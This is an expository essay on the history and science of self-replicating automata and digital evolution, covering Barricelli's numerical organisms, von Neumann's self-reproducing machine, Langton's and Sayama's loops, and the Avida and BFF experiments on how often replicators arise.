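# Self-replicating automata and digital evolution as routes to self-improving code

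## What does it take for programs to evolve?

Digital evolution is the study of computer programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for space. Researchers have pursued it since the middle of the twentieth century, partly to understand living things and partly in the hope that useful programs might arise without anyone designing them. It centers on self-replicators, which are patterns or programs that produce copies of themselves. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann founded the theory by working out how a machine might build offspring more complex than itself. Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first experiments in 1953, using populations of numbers that reproduced on the computer von Neumann's group had built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

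Biologists have their own reason to want such systems. The biologist Thomas Ray points out in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that life on earth presumably belongs to a single family tree, so biologists have only one case to study.

Evolution by natural selection needs replication, variation that offspring inherit, and selection, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others. None of these requires cells or DNA. In his first paper on the subject, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, published in Italian in 1954, Barricelli concluded that the principle should hold for anything that reproduces and mutates, including numbers. Tim Taylor (2026), in his *News archive*, describes it as the first published report of computational experiments in artificial life, the field that tries to recreate the processes of life in artificial media.

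### Numbers that copy themselves

Barricelli's world is a strip of squares, each either empty or holding a whole number. The strip changes in steps called generations. His fullest account, *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), begins with the simplest rule he could find. In each generation, a number *n* stays in its square and is also copied |*n*| squares away, to the right if *n* is positive and to the left if it is negative. When two numbers land in the same square, they collide, and the square then holds their sum minus the number it held before. A strip of six squares is enough to show how this rule works.

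| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | 3 | | | | | −2 |
| Generation 1 | 3 | | | 1 | | −2 |
| Generation 2 | 3 | | | | 1 | −2 |

The 3 and the −2 both send a copy to square 4, where they collide and leave a 1, a number different from either parent. One generation later the same two numbers collide there again. This time the subtraction cancels the sum (3 − 2 − 1 = 0) and empties the square, but the 1 has already copied itself to square 5, so the change is heritable. Over many generations the numbers that survive best under these rules crowd out the rest, which is a kind of adaptation.

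Barricelli was not satisfied, and complained that however many mutations occurred, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He thought biology faced the same difficulty. A single gene, defined as the smallest piece of hereditary material that can be exchanged, usually has two variants and sometimes a few more, and selection can only pick the best of them. Starting with an amoeba would not help, because a theory of evolution also has to explain the amoeba's complexity.

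Barricelli's answer was symbiogenesis, an early twentieth-century theory that a cell's genes descend from independent, virus-like organisms that joined together. If *n* genes with two variants each form an association, it can take 2ⁿ forms, an enormous number when there are several thousand genes. Having so many possible forms doesn't guarantee that selection can find the good ones. Whether it can is a much harder question, which Barricelli could only approach by experiment.

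### Making the numbers depend on each other

He therefore changed the copying rule so that no number could multiply alone. A number *n* now leaves its square and moves *n* places. If the square where it arrives held a different number *m* in the previous generation, a second copy of *n* goes to the place *m* squares from where *n* started. (If that square held a different number too, the process repeats.)

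| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | | 3 | | | −1 | |
| Generation 1 | 3 | | | −1 | 3 | |

Here the 3 moves to square 5, which the −1 has just left. This causes the 3 to be copied, and the second 3 goes one square to the left of the original because the neighbour is −1. The −1 itself only moves, because no other number causes it to be copied.

Barricelli first ran this rule without mutation, leaving a square empty whenever two different numbers collided in it. Starting with only the numbers 5, 1 and −3, the strip settled within a few generations into a repeating pattern of eight squares: 5, −3, 1, −3, blank, −3, 1, blank. He called a pattern like this, which reproduced as a whole, a symbioorganism. He warned that this and his other biological terms named mathematical concepts, not living things.

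A genome is the inherited string of instructions or symbols that mutation changes, and in a symbioorganism it is the string of numbers. A variation operator is anything that turns parents into altered offspring, and Barricelli's symbioorganisms had two. One was mutation, which occurred once he again let collisions leave new numbers behind. The other was crossing, which he had not written into the rules. When he placed the pattern (9, −11, 1, −7) to the left of (5, −11, 1, −3), a third pattern, (5, −11, 1, −7), appeared between them. The parents differed in their first and last numbers, and the new pattern had the first number of the right-hand parent and the last number of the left-hand one.

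Parasites also appeared. Barricelli filled a row by tossing two coins for each square, writing 1 for two heads, −1 for two tails and nothing for one of each, then worked out the following generations using a mutation rule. Several symbioorganisms formed. One of them, (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, blank), lost its numbers one by one when it was alone, until none remained. When placed next to the simpler pattern (1, −1), it reproduced normally but gradually destroyed its host. Barricelli had not written parasitism into the rules. He came to regard it as one of the main nuisances of the work, because a run would often end with a parasite that wiped out its host and then died out without it.

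### Five thousand generations at Princeton

Barricelli repeated this on a larger scale on the IAS machine, the computer at Princeton. *From Idea to Reality* (2020), a chapter by Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, describes how he worked night shifts, when the machine was free from defence calculations, on a circular strip of 512 squares whose numbers ran from −40 to +40. He returned for more runs in 1954 and 1956. *Meet the Father of Digital Life*, in Nautilus, adds that he drew his starting numbers from shuffled playing cards.

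The first runs stalled within a few hundred generations, when a single primitive symbioorganism took over the whole strip. After that, the collisions that produced mutations stopped, so nothing could change. New mutation rules mostly led to a different final winner, or to a disordered strip in which anything that formed soon perished. Barricelli eventually succeeded by imposing variety from outside. He used different mutation rules in different stretches of the strip, ran several strips in parallel, and swapped segments between them every 200 or 500 generations. He admitted that he did not properly understand why this worked, and that later attempts with the same method were more likely than not to fail unless he reused the same combination of rules.

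With these measures, runs lasted beyond 5,000 generations. Genomes grew longer, and every number in them was replaced several times. To test whether the later organisms had improved, Barricelli put the dominant pattern of generation 5,000 in competition with its predecessor from generation 1,800, on a strip with the rules under which both had evolved. After about two dozen generations, the older pattern was gone. In two further contests, between other symbioorganisms, the one that had evolved longest also won.

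This is evidence of a narrow improvement. The later patterns had become better at displacing other patterns under one particular set of rules, but there is no sign that they had become better at anything else. After about generation 1,800, when the leading organisms had settled into a repeating period of 72 numbers, evolution continued more slowly until Barricelli stopped the run. The Institute for Advanced Study's page *Nils A. Barricelli* describes long stretches in which the dominant species stayed the same before a different one suddenly replaced it.

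Barricelli's analysis was thin by modern standards. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, rebuilt his system at a workshop in Copenhagen and again saw patterns organise themselves and spread. They note that he lacked the resources to verify the lifelike properties he claimed. They measured population sizes and information content but did not follow individual symbioorganisms, and they only sketched an experiment for self-repair, one of his more striking claims.

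### Teaching the numbers a game

In the Princeton runs, a pattern did well only by leaving more copies than its rivals, and nobody scored the organisms. This kind of selection is called implicit fitness. In explicit fitness, the experimenter defines a score or reward that guides selection. Barricelli moved towards explicit fitness in 1959 and 1960 to find out whether symbioorganisms could become good at a task he set them.

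The task was Tac Tix, a simple board game related to Nim. Barricelli ran the experiments on an IBM 704 computer in New York, with worlds of 3,072 squares. When two symbioorganisms tried to copy numbers into the same square, they now played a game and the winner took it, whereas before the collision had produced a mutation. A fixed procedure read sixteen consecutive numbers of each genome as a strategy. This gave the organisms a clear phenotype, which is what a genome does when something builds or runs it. The numbers were the genome, and the way the organisms played was the phenotype. In the earlier experiments the two were hard to tell apart, because a pattern did little except copy itself.

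Taylor and Dorin report that in several runs a growing share of the symbioorganisms played with some measurable skill. Barricelli measured skill by the number of correct final decisions the winner made, and human novices typically score 1 or 2 in their first few games. Other runs did not show the same improvement. In at least one, a parasite evolved that never became an efficient player, relied on its host to win games, and held back the host's further progress.

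Taylor and Dorin also report Alexander Galloway's criticism that a predefined game restricted what could evolve, because the game did not change along with the players. I think the restriction was that the sixteen numbers always encoded a Tac Tix strategy, so they could never encode anything else. Barricelli seems to have recognized this limitation. In 1987, at the age of 75, he published suggestions for a system, which he left for someone else to program, in which symbioorganisms could influence their surroundings directly by building structures such as membranes.

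### Grids and simulated computers

Barricelli's strip is a simple cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states and are all updated together by one local rule. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of nearby cells. The grid may have one dimension, like the strip, or two, like the squared paper on which von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machine. No separate processor runs the patterns. The rule plays the part of physics, and a self-replicator is a configuration that the rule turns into several configurations of the same form. How much copying the experimenter builds into the rule matters a great deal. Barricelli's rule already made numbers copy themselves, and he asked what they could turn into, whereas von Neumann wanted to know how to assemble parts that could not copy themselves into something that could.

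Most later experiments use a virtual machine instead, a simulated computer with its own instructions and memory. The genome is then an ordinary program, a list of instructions such as adding two numbers, jumping to another line, or writing a value into memory. A self-replicating program that mutates and competes inside a virtual machine is called a digital organism. It usually has to contain the instructions that copy it, so a mutation can damage its ability to reproduce. A virtual machine lets the experimenter set how often copying goes wrong and how much running time each program receives. The organisms also cannot simply spread to other computers, because an ordinary processor cannot run their instructions.

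Ashford and colleagues observe that in most grids and virtual machines, the rules that interpret the genome stay fixed, whereas in a living cell the machinery that reads the genes itself evolved. They suggest that the interpreter may have to evolve too, but this is still a conjecture, and their experiments did not test it.

### What "unguided" can mean

Nobody designed the pattern that won at generation 5,000, but Barricelli chose the copying rule, discarded unproductive mutation rules, and arranged for strips to exchange segments when they stopped producing anything new. Every experiment of this kind has a designer, so it is more useful to ask where the guidance enters than whether it exists. It helps to distinguish three grades of guidance.

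The least guided approach is blind variation with implicit fitness, as in Barricelli's Princeton runs. Variation is blind when changes occur without regard to whether they are likely to help. Blind changes need not be random. Many of Barricelli's collision rules determined every mutation exactly, and he got comparable results when he tried random numbers instead. Under implicit fitness, programs gain abilities only if those abilities help them leave copies.

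In blind variation with explicit fitness, changes are still undirected, but the experimenter defines success. For example, a program that sorts a list correctly might receive more offspring than one that does not. The Tac Tix runs were similar, although the symbioorganisms still had to reproduce by their own copying rule, and winning only decided which one got a contested square. Explicit fitness lets the experimenter select for something useful, but it limits progress to improvements that the score can measure.

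Finally, a human programmer or, more recently, a language model trained on human-written code may propose the changes. Prior knowledge of programs then keeps many of the worst changes from being proposed. Selection may still determine what survives, but any improvement is partly due to that knowledge, so success is weak evidence about what blind variation could have achieved.

Taylor and Dorin recount that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked an audience at Moscow State University in 1961 whether machines could reproduce and, in doing so, go through a "progressive evolution" towards machines better than the originals. He saw no fundamental argument against it, reasoning that if living things are material systems and can do this, machines should in principle be able to as well. This argument doesn't settle what it takes in practice, or whether the improvement lasts. Barricelli's numbers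 improved for a while at surviving and, less reliably, at one small game. Can such a process, at any of the three grades of guidance, make programs that keep getting more capable?

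## When can a machine build something more complex than itself?

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann described two seemingly obvious observations that conflict. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. More generally, a machine that builds another needs a complete description of it and the means to carry out that description, so the builder should always be the more complicated of the two. If each machine built the next, they would get simpler at every step. Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over evolutionary time their descendants have become far more complicated. Von Neumann thought it inconceivable that the early, simple organisms had contained any description of the later ones.

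According to *From Idea to Reality*, he asked this because he wanted immensely complex machines that could work on scientific and engineering problems, and he saw self-reproduction and evolution as a way to get them.

### A threshold of complexity

Von Neumann proposed that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build simpler machines. Above that number, he thought, a machine can build others at least as complicated as itself, and the process can become "explosive", with each generation able to do more than the last. He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions, assuming one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

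He also admitted that his idea of complication was "vague, unscientific, and imperfect". He meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, regardless of how intricate its structure is. Since he could not measure that, he stated the threshold in numbers of parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. Adding a thousand idle girders to a machine, for example, increases the number of parts without enabling it to do anything more. He expected a proper definition to come from studying examples, just as physicists studied simple mechanical systems for a long time before arriving at the concepts of energy and entropy.

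*A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* reproduces the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch's 1952 restatement of the proposal. I. J. Good's idea was that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway growth in intelligence. Von Neumann's claim is weaker, because his machines build whatever their descriptions specify and do not design anything.

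### Constructor, copier and controller

How hard the problem is depends on what counts as a part. If whole organisms count, there is nothing to explain, but if the parts are atoms, the theory has to explain chemistry too. Von Neumann settled on about a dozen kinds of parts. In his first model, a machine floats among an unlimited supply of switches, rigid girders, contracting "muscles", and devices that weld or cut. He ignored fuel and energy. A description is a chain of girders that encodes a binary message, with a side girder for each 1 and none for each 0. The notation φ(X) stands for the chain that describes machine X.

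The design combines three machines:

- The constructor A takes φ(X) and builds X from loose parts, using up the chain as it goes. It is a universal constructor, meaning a machine that can build any machine of a given class from a description.
- The copier B takes φ(X) and produces two copies of it.
- The controller C starts B, then starts A, then attaches the remaining copy of φ(X) to the new X and cuts the pair loose.

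Together they give

A + B + C + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

So far nothing contradicts the rule that machines build only simpler things. The description φ(X) is as complicated as X, and two copies of a chain are no more complicated than one. But X can be any machine, including A + B + C itself:

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

The machine has reproduced, in these steps:

| Step | Machines | Descriptions |
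|---|---|---|
| Start | A + B + C | one |
| C starts B | A + B + C | two |
| C starts A | A + B + C, and a new A + B + C | one |
| C joins and releases | parent and offspring | one, attached to the offspring |

The parent ends up without a description, so it cannot reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's unfinished work for publication, pointed out that having the copier make three copies would solve this. Von Neumann argued that his reasoning was not circular, even though the machine's description has to describe the machine that uses it, because he had defined A, B and C to work for any X before choosing a particular one. None of A, B or C can reproduce alone.

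### Adding a fourth machine

Now suppose that the description also specifies a machine D, which can do anything at all. With R standing for the reproducing machine A + B + C, the result is

R + φ(R + D) → R + D + φ(R + D)

The parent has no D and the offspring has one, so the parent has built something with more parts than itself. Although the extra complexity was arguably already in the description, mutation can produce descriptions that no ancestor had.

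Von Neumann considered a random change to a single element. If the change hits the working parts of A, B or C, the machine usually fails to reproduce properly. If it hits the part of the description that specifies A, B or C, the machine may produce an offspring, but the offspring will be sterile. If it hits the part that specifies D, the offspring has a different machine, D′, and passes D′ on to its own offspring. He thought most random changes would be lethal, but some would be harmless and heritable.

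Changing one element leaves the description the same length, so descriptions can only grow if some errors add elements. Taylor explains in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that von Neumann saw the copier, B, as the essential feature of the design because a copier of fixed size can copy a description of any length.

### Why copy a description and not the machine?

The design uses each description twice. A interprets it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. If A had to build the offspring's description as well, the instructions would need to include a description of themselves, which would need to include another, and so on forever.

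Von Neumann's later version, on a grid of cells, shows the same difficulty in numbers. Suppose a machine fits into a rectangle of α × β cells. A plan that lists the state of every cell contains αβ numbers, and six more give the rectangle's position and size. With a punctuation mark after each number, the plan takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells, more than twice the size of the machine, so it cannot fit inside. Placing the plan next to the machine and copying it separately avoids the problem. Living cells also copy their DNA in one process and use it as instructions in another. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, note that von Neumann drew this distinction before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

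Von Neumann also considered self-inspection, in which a machine examines its own parts and builds a duplicate without a stored description. A copier can work along a chain from end to end, but a machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to track which ones the copier has already recorded. A more basic difficulty is that a working machine may react when probed. Copying requires what he called a "quasi-quiescent" structure, one that reading does not essentially disturb. With a separate description, only the description has to be quiescent, and the rest of the machine can be as active as its job requires.

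Taylor adds that in von Neumann's design, mutations can rewrite the part of the description that specifies D without changing the instructions for reproduction. A self-inspecting machine may have no part that mutation can alter so safely. Von Neumann also preferred descriptions that list the steps of construction in order, like a recipe. A mutation in an early step can then change the whole machine, while one in a late step makes a small adjustment. These reasons suggest that machines with separate descriptions will evolve more readily, but they do not rule out lasting evolution in self-inspecting machines. Taylor mentions that other researchers have designed machines that reproduce by self-inspection.

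### The machine on a grid

Floating parts were hard to treat mathematically, so von Neumann took the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's suggestion and moved his machine to a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which each cell has 29 possible states. One state is blank. Cells in other states act as wires that carry pulses in one direction, or as junctions that combine pulses. The right sequence of pulses turns a blank cell into a working one, or a working cell back into a blank. A machine can therefore extend an arm into blank cells and build something there.

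*From Idea to Reality* cites a 1955 estimate that one machine with its description would need about 200,000 cells. No computer of the time could have run it. Von Neumann had planned a series of increasingly lifelike models, but he had designed only this one in detail when he died in 1957, and other researchers had to complete it.

*An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first implementation, from 1994, by Pesavento and Renato Nobili. They added three states to the original 29 so that signals could cross and single cells could store a bit. The description is a tape, a row of cells that hold 0s and 1s. The constructor reads these in groups of five. The groups 11001, 10101 and 10011 move the building arm right, up and down. Most other groups set the state of the cell at the tip of the arm, and the arm then moves one cell to the left.

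The reading head goes over the tape several times. It finds where the new tape should go, measures the length of the old one, copies it bit by bit, and finally reads it in groups of five bits to build the new machine and start it with a pulse. The head copies 10101 one cell at a time, then reads it during construction as a command to move the arm up.

The machine's body has 6,329 cells, its tape has 145,315, and making one copy takes about 63 billion steps. When the article appeared in 1995, the machine's designers had not yet seen it finish a copy. Pesavento thought machines of this kind were poor models of living things because they are deterministic and cannot tolerate faults.

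### What did von Neumann prove?

Burks treated the design as a solution to the problem of self-reproduction, and then had to explain why that problem was hard. On a grid where a cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on, a single "on" cell reproduces itself across the whole grid. To exclude such trivial cases, Burks proposed in 1970 that a self-reproducing automaton must also be a universal Turing machine, a computer that can carry out any computation given enough memory.

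In *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, McMullin recounts how Burks's criterion failed. In 1973, Gabor Herman described a grid whose cells reproduced as trivially as crystals grow but also included the working head of a universal computer. The grid met the criterion and was simpler than von Neumann's. In 1984, Christopher Langton proposed instead that a self-reproducing machine must copy and decode its description in separate processes. His own small loop of cells passed this test, but McMullin considers the loop trivial too.

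Growing crystals make more of themselves, but von Neumann said that self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo heritable mutations. McMullin concludes that von Neumann's real problem was how machines could build machines more complex than themselves in a general and open-ended way. Solving it would require exhibiting a family of machines that vary widely in complexity and are connected by possible mutations. Each machine should also be able to reproduce itself, which is necessary but not sufficient for natural selection.

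The machines A + B + C + D, with every possible D, look like such a family. A series of small changes to the description could lead from any D to any other, and every machine along the way could still reproduce. This assumes that D never interferes with the rest of the machine. A mutant D′ that blocked the building arm would prevent the machine from reproducing, even if the mutation left the instructions for A, B and C unchanged. The argument does not establish how many routes to greater complexity remain without such machines.

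McMullin is right about the aim, but Burks's emphasis fits what von Neumann could treat rigorously. In the manuscript on the cellular model, von Neumann promised to show that machines can build other machines, that one machine can build every other, and that machines can reproduce. He also asked whether machines could evolve to become more complicated and more efficient, but wrote that this question first had to be formulated more clearly, particularly what "efficiency" meant. His case for evolutionary growth therefore rested on the design, without the rigorous treatment he planned for construction and reproduction.

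### What the environment supplies

Taylor thinks the debate over trivial reproduction should have focused on how many different forms can pass on their differences, which is what matters for evolution, rather than mostly on how much of the copying a machine does for itself. He still finds it useful to ask which of A, B, C and D are on the tape and which the environment provides. In von Neumann's grid, all four are on the tape and the environment supplies only the rules for individual cells. In Tierra, Ray's system of competing programs, Taylor finds that only B and D are on the tape, so the machinery that interprets the programs cannot evolve.

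Putting more on the tape lets mutations break the copying process. Taylor suggests that a good starting point for evolution might leave most of the copying to the environment, so that nearly every variant could reproduce. But if every variant were copied equally well, selection could not favor any of them. Barricelli's second rule avoided this problem because numbers could reproduce only in combination with other numbers, and some combinations did better than others.

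### Computation without replication

Cotler and colleagues show that a cellular automaton can be able to carry out any computation and still not support self-replicators. This is surprising because general-purpose programming languages all have quines, which are programs that print their own source code.

An automaton can be universal in two senses. It is locally universal if a finite pattern in it can act as a universal computer, taking up more space as it needs more memory. It is globally universal if it can imitate every other automaton of the same dimension across the entire grid, with blocks of its cells standing for the other automaton's cells. Both definitions limit how complex the encoding and decoding may be, since otherwise the translation could do the computing instead of the automaton.

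Their counterexample is a one-dimensional automaton in which several heads move along a row of cells, reading and writing. A single head can carry out any computation. As a head leaves a cell, it marks the cell with an arrow showing which way it went. If a head comes close to another head, or reaches a cell that another has marked, it stops for good. The heads therefore cannot exchange information, and no head can create a new one or make use of an existing one. A head can still write out a description of itself, as a quine does, so the automaton can contain what von Neumann called a copier. It cannot contain a constructor, which would turn the description into a second head.

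The result is a strict hierarchy, in which each class is contained in the next and is smaller than it:

globally universal ⊊ universal self-replicating ⊊ locally universal

The middle class contains automata that support patterns that can both replicate and carry out any computation. It includes every globally universal automaton, because such an automaton can imitate one that has these patterns. It also includes some automata that are not globally universal. Some reversible automata, whose rules can also run backwards, support universal self-replicators, but no reversible automaton can imitate an irreversible one of the same dimension. Self-replication is possible even in one dimension. Cotler and colleagues showed this by confining von Neumann's machine to a strip of fixed height and encoding the strip as a single row of cells with many more states.

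Their test for non-trivial replication is deliberately weak. A bounded pattern must change over time and produce any number of copies that go through the same changes. This makes the negative result strong, because an automaton that fails a weak test also fails every stricter one. Passing is little evidence that an automaton supports evolution, since the test doesn't require copies to inherit mutations. It can be hard to determine whether a particular automaton supports even replication. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two states, is locally universal, and they conjecture, without proof, that it supports universal self-replicators.

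### What selection would favour

Von Neumann's architecture makes it possible for machines to have more complex descendants, but does not ensure that those descendants will spread. A longer description takes longer to copy, and a larger machine needs more parts and more time to build. Unless a larger D helps a machine survive or reproduce, machines with a smaller D, or none, will tend to leave more copies. Von Neumann hoped that D would do useful work, such as solving equations, but under implicit fitness such work alone gives a machine no advantage.

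The outcome therefore depends heavily on the environment. Von Neumann said that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without specifying its surroundings. His grid gives a machine blank space to build in but no problems whose solution would help it multiply. His design also has no provision for energy or repair.

Life on earth shows that a similar arrangement can produce great complexity in a richer environment. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who judged in 1979 that discoveries about evolution since 1948 tended to support von Neumann. Organisms had become more complex by changing and extending their genetic instructions, without redesigning their basic biochemical machinery.

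Von Neumann left open how the first self-reproducing machine could arise without a designer, saying only that if one appeared by accident, many would follow, provided the surroundings were reasonable. An accident that had to assemble at least several million parts would be very hard to believe in. But copying alone needs far fewer parts. Langton's loop, which copies itself without being a universal constructor, has only 86 cells. Edgar Codd also reduced the number of cell states from 29 to 8.

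## How simple can a self-replicator be, and can one arise by chance?

Von Neumann showed that a machine he designed could reproduce itself, and his successors asked how much of it was necessary. A self-replicator can be simple because its cells have few possible states, because it occupies few cells, or because the grid's rule does most of the copying. A replicator that is simpler in one of these ways is often more complex in another.

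### Codd's signals

The computer scientist Edgar Codd published his eight-state grid in 1968. Christopher Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, describes its main component, the data path, which is a line of cells in state 1 (the core) with a line of cells in state 2 (the sheath) on each side. A signal is a cell in state 4, 5, 6 or 7, followed by a cell in state 0. The pair travels along the core at one cell per step:

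| Core cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Where a path forks, a copy of the signal continues down each branch. Some sequences of signals change the path when they reach its end. A 7 followed by a 6 lengthens the path by one cell, because the 7 turns the cap at the end into core and the 6 builds new sheath around that core. Other sequences turn or shorten the path. Codd's machine uses one path to read a tape and another as an arm that builds whatever the tape describes, so it is still a universal constructor.

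Codd's self-replicating machine used simpler cells than von Neumann's, with only eight states each, but it was much larger. When Tim Hutton completed Codd's design in 2009, it took up more than 283 million cells, compared with about 150,000 for Pesavento's version of von Neumann's machine. The blog post *Fully self-directed replication* (2018) cites an estimate that simulating one replication would take 1,000 years. John Devore adjusted Codd's rules slightly in 1973 and needed fewer than 100,000 cells, so the eight states were not the main reason for the size of Codd's machine.

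### Langton's loop

Langton objected to requiring universal construction for self-reproduction. Nobody has shown that any organism can build every machine of some general class, and the first self-replicating molecules almost certainly could not. He required only that a pattern direct its own copying and pass his test of separate copying and decoding.

Langton based his design on one of Codd's minor components, a data path bent into a closed loop with a branch leading off it. Codd had used it as a clock. A signal in the loop circulates indefinitely and sends a copy down the branch each time it passes the fork. Langton realized that such a loop could store a program. It would need no tape, reading head or decoding machinery, because the circulating signals could themselves be the building instructions.

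Codd's sequence for lengthening a path by one cell takes up six cells, so a loop seemed too small to hold the instructions for building another loop of its own size. Langton solved this in two ways. He made the loop square, so that it only had to store the instructions for one side and one corner and could use them four times. He also rewrote the grid's rule to shorten the instructions, so that a single 7 lengthens the arm by one cell and two 4s in a row turn it left.

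The whole genome is six 7s followed by two 4s. Replication proceeds as follows:

1. The signals circulate in the parent loop. At the fork, one copy of each stays in the loop and another travels out along the arm.
2. The copies that reach the tip of the arm extend it by six cells and turn it left. Each further circuit adds another side and corner.
3. After three turns, the arm runs into its own side and fuses with it, which closes the daughter loop with a set of signals inside.
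4. Signals collide at the new junction and produce a 5 and a 6. The 5 travels back to the parent, removes the connection between the loops, and starts a new arm at the parent's next corner. The 6 enters the daughter and starts an arm there.

After 151 steps there are two identical loops, each of which fits into a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells. If a loop's next building site is occupied, the loop withdraws its arm and blocks its own path, which erases its signals one by one. The colony therefore grows like a coral reef, with living loops around the edge and empty ones in the middle.

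Langton gave up universal construction to make his self-replicating loop simpler. His signals are individually more powerful than Codd's but less general as a set, and they can build little besides loops. In von Neumann's terms, the loop has no machine D, the part of the offspring that could be anything. Langton also moved some of the work of copying from the pattern into the rule. He argued that this was acceptable as long as the pattern remained mainly responsible, because molecules also rely on chemistry to help copy them.

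Others reduced the loop further or added to it. According to Wikipedia's *Byl's loop*, John Byl designed a 12-cell loop in 1989 that uses six possible states per cell and copies itself in 25 steps. Cotler and colleagues mention a later loop, by Perrier, Sipper and Zahnd, that can carry out any computation as well as copy itself. Small size therefore does not rule out useful work, but Langton's loops cannot evolve towards it because every living loop is an exact copy of the first.

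### Loops that evolve

Hiroki Sayama took two steps to make Langton's loops evolve. In 1998 he added a ninth state that dissolves a loop when something goes wrong, usually when it runs out of room. Dead loops fill Langton's grid permanently, but Sayama's structurally dissolvable loop leaves room for new ones, so reproduction can continue in a finite space. The loops still did not evolve, because the rule covered few situations outside normal reproduction, and an unusual encounter was more likely to destroy a loop than to change it.

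In *A new structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop evolving in a simple cellular automata space*, Sayama (1999) then revised the rule so that loops kept working in a wider range of situations, and called the result the evoloop. A collision between two loops can leave behind a working loop with a different sequence of signals, which it passes on to its offspring. The grid has no randomness, and Sayama added no mechanism for mutation. All the variation comes from collisions between the loops' bodies, so the phenotype alters the genome.

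Small loops outcompete larger ones because they have shorter sides to build, so they reproduce faster and occupy free space first. One of Sayama's demonstrations, *Self-reproduction of the evoloop*, starts with a loop of species 13, where the number indicates size. Oros and Nehaniv (2007) report in *Sexyloop* that eventually all the loops still able to reproduce belonged to species 4, the smallest and fastest. In response, they added a tenth state and new rules that let loops transfer genetic material to each other.

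In *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) regard the evoloop as proof that Darwinian evolution is possible in a deterministic cellular automaton. I agree, but the evoloop adapted by losing structure.

Loops of the same size can differ genetically because they can carry their growing and turning signals in different positions. Christopher Salzberg, who wrote his 2003 thesis, *Emergent Evolutionary Dynamics of Self-Reproducing Cellular Automata*, under Sayama's supervision, later worked with him to trace the ancestry of individual loops. They found that the number of possible arrangements grows steeply with size, so counting species by size had hidden much of the genetic diversity. A population therefore loses potential variety as its loops shrink towards species 4.

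### Counting every short program

People designed the first copy of each of these loops. To estimate how often a replicator arises by chance, researchers can generate programs at random or generate every possible program. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) generated every possible program in Avida, a virtual machine in which digital organisms compete for space and running time.

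Avida's language has 26 instructions, so there are about 209 billion (26⁸) possible programs of eight instructions. C G and colleagues tested each of them and found that 914 could replicate, about one in 228 million. None of the roughly 8 billion programs of seven instructions could, and earlier searches had found no replicators with five or six instructions.

They express the rarity as an amount of information:

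−log₂₆(914 / 26⁸) ≈ 5.9

The unit is one fully specified instruction. If only one program in the set could replicate, the value would be 8, since every position would have to be right. Because 914 can, only the equivalent of 5.9 positions has to be right. The rarity of replicators therefore depends on how much has to be right rather than on program length. Adding positions that can contain any instruction doesn't make a program less likely to replicate.

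Such a search would take far too long to find a typical handwritten replicator. Avida experiments usually start with a handwritten program, which typically has 15 instructions. If it were the only replicator of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

These replicators can be short partly because Avida's language has built-in instructions for steps of self-replication. All 914 contain an instruction that allocates memory for the offspring, one that copies a single instruction and moves on to the next, and one that splits the offspring off. The count would be different in a language without these instructions.

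### A soup of random programs

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, most of them at Google, let random programs act on each other instead of testing them separately. They used BFF, their variant of the eight-command programming language Brainfuck. A BFF program is a string of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two heads along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or repeat a section of code. The other values do nothing when the machine reaches them, although zero is also used to end loops.

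The soup contains 131,072 programs, which start as random bytes. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random and joins each pair into a 128-byte string. It runs the string as one program, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. Since code and data share the string, a program can overwrite itself and its partner. Nobody scores the programs, so any selection is by implicit fitness.

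One replicator from these runs consists of a short loop of code and its mirror image. On each pass, the loop copies one byte, then moves the reading head one place right and the writing head one place left. This writes the program backwards over its partner, which produces a correct copy because the program reads the same in both directions.

To detect takeovers, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured what they call high-order entropy, which is roughly how varied the individual bytes are minus how much space each byte takes after compression. Random bytes do not compress, so they score near zero. A soup full of copies of one program compresses well and scores high.

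In 1,000 runs with a low mutation rate, replicators took over 40% of the soups within 16,000 epochs. Three further sets of 1,000 runs tested where the replicators came from:

- Without mutation, and with a fixed schedule of pairings, takeovers occurred in about 50% of the runs.
- When the runs stopped after 128 epochs, there were only 3 takeovers, so few soups can have contained a successful replicator from the start.
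- When they placed one handwritten replicator in each soup and again stopped after 128 epochs, 22% of the soups were taken over.

The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other, not just from lucky starting bytes or random mutations. The runs without mutation show that mutation is unnecessary. But all these results count only takeovers, so a replicator that appeared and soon vanished would not have been counted.

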